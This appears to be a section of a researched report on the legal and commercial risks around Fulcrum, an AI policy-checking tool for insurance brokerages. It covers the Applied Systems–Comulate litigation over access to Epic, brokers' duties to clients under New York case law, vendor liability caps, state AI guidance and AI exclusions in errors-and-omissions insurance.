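Unlike Insurify, Fulcrum sells to brokerages, many of them large, and depends on them keeping their clients. A milder version of the February scare could even help its sales, because a broker whose shares have fallen is under pressure to cut costs. But if enough clients left, brokerages would have fewer policies to check and fewer account managers to buy licenses for.

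## Court cases and rules on data access and mistakes

Fulcrum's software depends on databases that other companies own. Without access to Applied Epic, the software could still read an uploaded policy and list the discrepancies, but account managers like Heffernan's Lauren Sebastiani would again have to enter the corrections by hand.

Applied Systems, which owns Epic, spent the first half of 2026 in court over whether it could withdraw this kind of access from Comulate, a startup whose software automates brokerages' accounting. Fulcrum does not appear as a party in any of the court papers or news reports found in searches.

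### Keys to Epic and a fake agency

Brokerages can connect outside programs to Epic through a software development kit, a set of tools for working with Epic's records. As Judge Manish Shah explains in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), Applied controls the kit by contract and issues each authorized customer a key that opens only that customer's data. A vendor that connects this way therefore needs permission from the brokerage and, in practice, from Applied.

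Comulate wanted somewhere to test its software. Its chief executive, Jordan Katz, says Applied Systems agreed in May 2023 to provide a test environment but never delivered it. In March 2024, Comulate signed up for Epic under the name PBC Consulting. According to Applied's *Amended Complaint* (2026), PBC described itself as a new agency with three experienced agents who wanted to connect HubSpot, a sales program.

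In October 2025, Applied noticed heavy traffic from this tiny agency. The agency's account made more than twelve million calls to Epic that year, above the average for companies at least fifty times its size. Applied's investigator traced the account's email address to the LinkedIn page of a Comulate engineer, whose profile picture was a stock photo.

Comulate admits that PBC wasn't a real agency. Katz calls it a "sandbox" account, isolated from real customer data, and says four senior Applied employees watched a demonstration that used it. Applied alleges that Comulate's leaders uploaded real customers' invoices to it.

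| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Applied sues Comulate in federal court in Illinois, alleging theft of trade secrets |
| 3 December 2025 | Comulate sues Applied in Delaware, a case it later drops |
| 19 January 2026 | Comulate files a federal antitrust suit against Applied in Illinois |
| 11 February 2026 | Shah grants Applied a preliminary injunction |
| 5 March, 21 April and 14 May 2026 | Shah refuses to order Applied to keep Comulate connected |
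| 30 June 2026 | Applied's deadline for ending the connection |

### Comulate's 81%

In its *Complaint* (2026), Comulate accuses Applied of using a monopoly in agency-management systems to take over accounting software. Comulate says Applied tried to buy it in 2023, failed, and began building a rival product called Recon. It alleges that Applied then delayed customers' access to the SDK, told them Comulate would soon go out of business, and threatened to cut off those who stayed with Comulate. Applied replies that Comulate is trying to distract from its own fraud.

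In the complaint, Comulate puts Epic's share of the large-brokerage market at more than 81%. According to a footnote, this is the share of the 100 largest US brokers' commercial retail revenue earned by those that use Epic. Because the figure is based on revenue, a few very large brokers could account for most of it. Comulate's lawyer later told the court that Applied had 92% of the market among brokerages with at least $100 million in revenue, which is a different group.

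Neither number has been tested at trial, but Applied itself advertises that more of the largest US agencies use its systems than any other vendor's. Customers quoted in the complaint say leaving a management system takes years. Fulcrum sells to many of the same large brokerages, so it can't easily avoid Epic by choosing other customers.

### What the judge found in February

Applied asked for the injunction only on its claim for breach of contract, so Shah did not decide whether Comulate had stolen trade secrets. (Comulate says Applied removed its core trade-secret allegations in January. Shah's opinion came after that change and still lists a trade-secret claim.)

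The breach of contract claim was more straightforward, and Shah concluded that Applied would probably win on it. PBC's agreements allowed two named people to use Epic to run an insurance agency and prohibited using it to develop software for sale. Comulate had used Epic to develop and demonstrate its product, and the investigator found at least twelve Comulate employees' email addresses in the account's documents. Applied had spent money on the investigation and had lost at least one customer to Comulate.

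Shah was not persuaded that Comulate had reverse-engineered Epic, meaning figured out how it works in order to copy it. Applied's investigator had inferred this from the volume of traffic. Shah found Comulate's analyst more convincing, who said that almost all the calls went to one kind of function, as they would if a program were repeatedly synchronizing records. Applied also failed to show that Comulate's product was a "derivative work" of Epic. A product can work with Epic without incorporating it, which helps other companies that sell such products.

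Shah's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) gave Comulate seven days to stop using anything it had learned through the fake agency. Comulate also had to stop selling products built with that information, except to customers it already shared with Applied. Applied had to deposit $1 million in case the injunction later proved wrongful.

### Comulate's attempts to stay connected

Applied and Comulate describe the rulings very differently in their published summaries. In Delaware, Judge David (2025) largely denied Comulate's request for a restraining order but granted a narrow temporary injunction, which mostly recorded promises Applied's lawyers had already made. Applied announced that the court had declined to support Comulate. Comulate's *Applied Systems Antitrust Litigation* describes the same order as "emergency protection" for its customers.

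The two companies also gave different accounts of the hearing on 5 March. Applied Systems reported that the court had found the antitrust claims insufficient. Comulate's *Court Declines to Intervene as Applied Forecloses Competition* (2026) says that the court had not addressed them, and that Shah thought Comulate was likely to succeed on a different claim, tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone else's contracts). Both companies agree that Shah didn't order Applied to keep the connection open.

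By 21 April, Comulate had statements from more than twenty customers. Shah still refused, describing Applied's conduct, in Comulate's account, as "harsh but authorized business practices".

The reasoning is clearest in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026) from 14 May. Shah gave two kinds of reason, one of them contractual. Applied can end its customer agreements at will, and a separate form lets it revoke a competitor's access. Comulate says it never signed that form. It also argued that customers' contracts with Applied authorized them to give Comulate access, according to MLex's *Comulate asks US judge to reconsider injunction against Applied Systems* (2026). Applied's lawyer answered that only some of the contracts list Comulate.

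Shah's other reason was that Comulate had lied to Applied. Shah said Applied probably did want to be rid of a competitor, but the lie also gave it a legitimate reason to stop authorizing Comulate. Comulate's lawyer told the court that twenty more customers had taken steps to leave, that fewer than 60 remained and that the company had laid off 20% of its staff.

The antitrust case itself was still undecided. In April, Applied Systems asked Shah to dismiss every claim in *Applied's Motion to Dismiss Comulate's Amended Complaint* (2026), arguing partly that Comulate had no standing to bring an antitrust case. Web searches found no ruling on the motion and no report of what happened to the remaining customers' connections on 30 June. The docket for case 26-cv-00591 would show any ruling.

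Comulate may get further with the antitrust claims than it did with the injunction. Celonis sued the software company SAP in a similar dispute over access to business data, and in October 2025 a federal court in California declined to dismiss most of the antitrust claims, according to Fenwick's *Cracks in the Data Door*. That ruling means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it occurred.

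### What the dispute means for Fulcrum

Nothing in the case suggests that Fulcrum did what Comulate did. Applied's lawyer told Shah that it would be inappropriate to punish the other companies that connect to Epic, because they had not behaved the same way. Applied also denies planning to close Epic to outsiders.

Fulcrum advertises its connection to Epic, but web searches found no public terms for it. The searches also didn't show whether the connection uses the SDK, or whether Fulcrum has its own agreement with Applied or relies on its customers' agreements. PIA National, a trade association for insurance agents, gives only a general description of software that connects to a brokerage's management system and inbox.

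These terms matter because only one of Shah's two reasons depends on the fake agency. A company that had been honest with Applied would have a better claim that cutting off its access was wrongful interference. But if that access depended on contracts like those in the Comulate case, Applied could still cite its right to end them.

Applied also has more reason to see Fulcrum as a competitor than it did in January. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Applied Systems builds AI directly into Epic to automate agency workflows* that Applied's own AI product, Epic Conductor, now targets policy checking. Graham Blackwell, who was Applied's president during the events in Comulate's complaint, has since become chief executive. The headline of Lucas (2026), *Applied's new CEO says standalone tools are a dead end*, gives his view of products sold separately from the management system.

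Higher fees may be more likely than a complete cutoff. Comulate alleges that Applied raised fees for connecting to Epic by up to 675%, which would turn a $10,000 fee into $77,500. An increase that large could cancel out much of what a brokerage saves with a policy-checking product. A brokerage considering Fulcrum could ask Fulcrum and Applied which contract covers the connection, how much notice Applied must give to end it, and who pays if the fee goes up.

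### The brokerage's duty to its client

A brokerage's client has no contract with the software company, so if the AI agent misses a discrepancy, the client will normally bring any claim against the brokerage.

In *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), New York's highest court said that an insurance agent must get the coverage a client asked for within a reasonable time, or tell the client that it can't. An agent normally has no continuing duty to suggest better coverage, unless the two have a special relationship. The brokerage in the earlier example, whose contractor client accepted a $2 million limit but received a $1 million policy, could be liable under this rule. It probably wouldn't be if the contractor had only ever asked for $1 million.

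The same court dealt with an unread policy in *American Building Supply v. Petrocelli Group* in 2012. A building-supply company said it had asked its broker for liability insurance covering injuries to its employees, but the policy excluded those injuries. Neither the company nor, apparently, the broker noticed until an employee was hurt and the carrier refused to pay. The broker argued that the company had received the policy and should have read it. The court let the lawsuit go ahead, holding that the company's failure to read the policy might at most reduce what it could recover.

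This is close to the invented case of Dunmore Roofing, whose policy contained an endorsement that removed cover for its warehouse work. Under the court's reasoning, a brokerage would struggle to defend itself by saying that its software had checked the policy. Other states are stricter with clients who don't read their policies, so the same facts could lead to a different outcome there.

*Murphy* also suggests a risk in Fulcrum's tools for finding coverage gaps. A brokerage that promises clients a regular AI review of everything they might need offers more than the law normally requires, and a client could use that promise to argue that a special relationship existed.

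### Who pays when software makes the mistake

The brokerage could try to recover its loss from the software company, but vendors write their contracts to prevent this. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, makes the customer responsible for evaluating the output and disclaims liability for the customer's "failure to review" it. Fulcrum's terms also make the customer responsible for review. A large brokerage may have negotiated better terms, since Fulcrum allows separately signed agreements alongside its standard ones.

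Business software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a brokerage pays $60,000 a year for its software and owes the contractor the missing $600,000. Under such a cap, it could recover at most a tenth of its loss, and only if it showed that the vendor was at fault.

Human review therefore catches some of the errors and settles who is responsible for the rest. An account manager who approves a list without opening the policy may catch few errors, but the approval still settles who is responsible for those that remain.

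Courts have only begun to deal with mistakes by AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they seem unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

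In the best-known American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the vendor whose software had screened his applications. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A vendor's contract with its customer therefore doesn't always protect it from claims by other people. However, the theory relies on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so a brokerage's client whose policy was missing an endorsement would need a different legal basis to sue the vendor.

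### State rules on AI

The main state guidance on AI in insurance is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in December 2023. About two dozen states had issued their own versions by 2025. The bulletin is addressed to insurers that hold certificates of authority, the license to issue policies. Brokerages hold producer licenses instead, so the bulletin doesn't apply to them directly. New York's 2024 circular letter on AI in underwriting and pricing is also written for insurers, as is Colorado's 2021 law on unfair discrimination by algorithms.

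The bulletin can still affect brokerages. It expects carriers to supervise AI that they obtain from other companies, so a carrier that lets a brokerage issue policies on its behalf might ask what software the brokerage uses. New York's older cybersecurity regulation covers licensed brokers, with exemptions for small ones, and requires them to vet vendors that handle private information. Those vendors would include a company that reads clients' policies and loss runs. None of these rules sets a standard for how accurately software must check a policy.

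### What errors and omissions insurers may exclude

Brokerages buy errors and omissions insurance against their own mistakes, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other kinds of liability insurance. It is broad enough to exclude a claim that merely arises from the use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but those are for general liability policies, which usually don't cover professional mistakes.

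A published exclusion form doesn't show how many brokerages have it in their own policies. If the exclusion applied to a $600,000 loss and the vendor's liability were capped at $60,000, the brokerage would have to pay the other $540,000 itself. If an insurance application asks about AI and the brokerage answers incorrectly, the insurer may also contest a claim.

Fortune (2025) reported on AIUC, a startup that planned to set standards for AI agents, audit them, and insure both vendors and customers against harm the agents cause. The price of the insurance would depend on how safe the agent proved to be.

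### Records that help and records that hurt

Fulcrum argues that checking every policy reduces a brokerage's exposure. It says on its product page that flagged discrepancies help a team "avoid costly oversights", and on its home page it promises "5x higher compliance" without defining compliance. The basic argument is sound, because a brokerage that corrects a limit in March won't face a claim over it in September. If a client does sue, the brokerage can show when it checked the policy and what it found.

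Brokerages also face some legal risk if they don't use such tools. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received the forecast, though few tugs carried them at the time. If reliable policy-checking software becomes cheap, a client's lawyer could make a similar argument about a brokerage that didn't use it.

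But the client's lawyer can usually demand the same records. Suppose the software flagged Dunmore's endorsement and the account manager dismissed the flag eleven seconds later. Ignoring that warning sounds much worse to a jury than overlooking a form on page 180, which is all the brokerage would have done without the software. A brokerage that checks thousands of policies and doesn't follow up on the results may be creating evidence against itself.

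Software can also repeat a mistake. Suppose a carrier adds a new endorsement to 300 of a brokerage's policies. If human checkers each independently miss it one time in five, they will overlook it on about 60 policies, and someone who catches it will probably warn the others. Software that misreads the form could miss it on all 300. If 2% of the clients whose endorsements were missed later had an uncovered loss of $600,000 each, the human misses would cost about $720,000 and the software's $3.6 million. But once somebody notices the problem, the software can recheck all 300 policies in an afternoon, while the clients still have time to get the endorsement removed.

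A brokerage that relies on the software could protect itself by acting on every discrepancy the software flags. It could also have someone read a random sample of policies in full, including ones with no reported discrepancies, and keep a record of that review too.
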